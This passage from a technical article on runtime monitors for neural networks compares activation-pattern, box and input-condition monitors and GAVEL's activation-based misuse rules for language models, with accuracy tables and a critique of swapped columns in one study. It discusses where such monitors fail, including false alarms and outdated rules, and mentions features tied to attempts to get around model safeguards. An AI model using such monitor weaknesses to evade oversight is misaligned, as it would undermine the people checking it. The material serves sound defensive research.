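An alarm always means that the pattern is outside the stored set, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. However, an alarm does not establish that the network's answer is wrong. At the strictest setting for digits, nearly 90% of the alarms were for correct answers.

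### Boxes around activations

On/off patterns ignore how large a neuron's value is. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead record the lowest and highest value of each neuron for each class. These ranges form a box. In the small network with neurons a, b, c and d, the three class 1 inputs give a box with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. The network also assigns the input (10, 0) to class 1, but a and b are both 10, so the box monitor raises an alarm. A pattern monitor would accept this input because (1, 0) also switches on both neurons.

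Boxes can also be too permissive. If two neurons are each on for half of a class but never together, the box still contains points where both are on. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping similar activations and drawing a separate box around each group.

The monitor was tested on unfamiliar classes rather than ordinary mistakes. The network was trained on some of a dataset's classes and then shown all of them, so its answer for any image from a missing class had to be wrong. The network's confidence was a poor warning sign, since on pictures of clothing it tended to be as confident about unfamiliar items as about familiar ones.

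When the team built the boxes from the test images as well as the training images, the false alarms necessarily disappeared, because a box contains every image used to build it. The larger boxes still often caught almost as many unfamiliar images as before. In one test with five familiar digits and five unfamiliar ones, widening the boxes by about 9% was also enough to remove all the false alarms.

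Boxes are quick to check. Monitoring four layers with boxes took about 2 seconds for 10,000 digit images, while monitoring on/off patterns in a single layer took 17 seconds. The pattern monitor also ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. Cheng and colleagues had avoided this on a layer of the same size by monitoring only the quarter of its neurons that most influenced the output.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

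Prophecy, the rule-mining tool, can label each of a network's answers "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". It first learns a decision tree for each chosen layer from examples the network got right and wrong. For a new input, each tree predicts "correct" or "incorrect", and Prophecy takes the majority prediction, or "uncertain" if there is a tie. In the 2025 version, Gopinath and colleagues ran the stored trees directly instead of searching a list of rules, which cut checking time by about 70% on average.

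DeepInfer, described in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024), makes the same kind of prediction from the input features. It starts with a condition on the output and works backwards through the layers to a condition on each feature. Layers can't usually be reversed exactly, so it uses an approximation. It then compares how often a new input violates the conditions with the average for a validation set. The result is closer to a score than to a guarantee, although the conditions are called preconditions. Ahmed and colleagues report a recall of 0.98 for the more accurate models.

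Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to replicate DeepInfer's results and succeeded for two of its four datasets. They also compared DeepInfer with two other monitors, Prophecy and SelfChecker. SelfChecker estimates the most likely class from each layer's values and raises an alarm if most layers disagree with the network's answer.

They conclude that DeepInfer performs best on average, but their tables contradict their definitions. A "true positive" should be a mistake that the monitor caught. Yet on CIFAR-10, DeepInfer's true positives and true negatives add up to 8,045, exactly the number of images that the network classified correctly. The same thing happens in every row for DeepInfer and Prophecy. The columns for true and false positives were presumably swapped, and swapping them back gives these rates:

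| Monitor | Data | Mistakes caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 29 models for tables of data | 47% | 48% |
| Prophecy | 29 models for tables of data | 47% | 17% |
| DeepInfer, moved to an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 76% | 49% |
| Prophecy | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1% |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | CIFAR-10 | 73% | 19% |
| SelfChecker | CIFAR-10 | 64% | 3% |

If this correction is right, DeepInfer flagged right and wrong answers at the same rate on tabular data, so its alarms didn't help identify mistakes overall. Prophecy did better, but more than half of the mistakes it caught came from two models that were right only 49% of the time. Without those two models, it caught 32% of mistakes and flagged 14% of correct answers.

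On CIFAR-10, Prophecy at first had too few mistakes to learn from, because the network was highly accurate on its training images. Balancing correctly and incorrectly classified examples raised detection from 10% to 73%, but also caused many more false alarms. SelfChecker had the best trade-off, but it took about 23 minutes to check the test images, compared with 26 seconds for Prophecy.

These results weakly favour activation checks over input checks. DeepInfer is only one way to derive input conditions, and a range written by an engineer may work much better. DeepInfer also couldn't run on image inputs, so Pinconschi and colleagues had to apply its conditions at an inner layer, which means its CIFAR-10 result doesn't test input rules.

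### Stopping early

A program can skip a network's later layers when an input's activations in an early layer match a pattern. Gopinath and colleagues did this to cut a digit classifier's running time by 22%, using only patterns that were right at least 98% of the time on validation images.

Accuracy fell from 0.9943 to 0.9903, which means 97 mistakes per 10,000 images instead of 57, or 70% more. A lower threshold for keeping patterns saves more time but causes more mistakes.

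Stopping early on a proved pattern would never change the network's answer. But the patterns that would save the most time are the hardest to prove. The "clear of conflict" pattern proved for ACAS Xu is in the fifth of six hidden layers, so using it would skip only the last hidden layer and the output layer. A proved input rule can skip the whole network, but it usually applies to far fewer inputs.

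### Safety rules for language models

A safety rule for a language model can state what the program should do when certain activations occur. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) write such rules in terms of 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxes. The rule for tax scams applies when a conversation includes both the "threaten" and "taxation" elements.

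The elements are outputs of a detector, a small network trained on the language model's activations, rather than single neurons. To collect examples of an element, the team asks the model to revise a short text while thinking about the element. About 300 examples per element are enough to train the detector. During a conversation, the detector estimates which elements are present at each token, and a program combines them using "and", "or" and "not".

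Rules can instead use sparse autoencoder features, which don't require anyone to choose the concepts beforehand. *ConceptGuard* (2025) found features related to attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but many had several meanings, which makes unambiguous rules hard to write.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL with the model Mistral-7B on nine kinds of misuse, using harmless conversations on similar topics to measure false alarms. Balanced accuracy averages the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations not flagged.

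| Method | What it reads | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Activations | 96% | Under 1% |
| One classifier for all nine kinds of misuse | Activations | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text | 93% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Text | 69% | Under 1% |
| Google's Perspective | Text | 55% | 2% |

The comparison with the moderation services isn't quite fair, because they look for fixed kinds of harm and may not cover scams or election propaganda. GPT-4 is a better comparison, since the team told it what to look for in each category before it read the text. It matched GAVEL on openly harmful conversations, so most of GAVEL's advantage over the moderation services there seems to come from stating the rule precisely rather than from reading activations. Activations may help more when the harm is less visible. In a test where a model worked self-promotion into medical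 advice, GAVEL detected 73% of cases and GPT-4 detected 24%.

False alarms could be a serious problem in practice. GAVEL flagged 0.8% of conversations from one general dataset but 8.8% from another. At the higher rate, if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor would raise about 88 false alarms for each real case. An appendix lists false-alarm rates of 9% for racism and 14% for online shopping scams, compared with zero for both in the main results. The same model, GPT-4.1, wrote both the detector's training texts and the main test conversations, which probably made the test easier.

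GAVEL adds only 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B takes per token, whereas using a judge like GPT-4 means running a second large model on the conversation.

People can change a GAVEL rule without retraining the detector if the elements they need already exist. A new element requires new examples and more training, so instructions to a judge that reads text are easier to edit. But GAVEL's rules are easier to audit than a classifier's weights. For example, a reader can compare the paper's two versions of its phishing rule and see that they don't match. The readable version includes asking the user to grant access, while the formula includes asking the user to provide information.

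### After retraining

An input range written by engineers keeps its meaning when the network changes, so they only have to repeat the test or proof. Other input rules can need more work. DeepInfer, for example, calculates its conditions from the network's weights, so it has to recalculate them for the new network.

Activation rules have to be mined again when the network changes. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes pattern and box monitors as versions of one procedure, which runs the training data through a given network and records the values at a chosen layer. Repeating this is often quick. Henzinger and colleagues needed under three minutes for 60,000 digit images, and most of that time went to grouping the activations. Repeating the proofs or working out again what the neurons respond to can take far longer.

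| Rule | What people can keep | What they have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Input range written by engineers | The condition | The test or proof |
| DeepInfer's input conditions | The data | The conditions and the violation threshold |
| Stored patterns or boxes | The training data | The patterns or boxes, and how much difference to allow |
| GAVEL's rules | The rules and the example texts | The activations, the detector and its thresholds |

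When the model changes, GAVEL can reuse more than any other activation method because its rules and examples are plain text. Rozenfeld and colleagues used the same rules and examples for four language models, but they still had to collect activations and train a detector for each model.

An outdated activation rule can fail without warning. If retraining swaps neurons c and d in the small network, a program that returns class 1 as soon as c is on will misclassify every class 2 input, even though the network's answers haven't changed.
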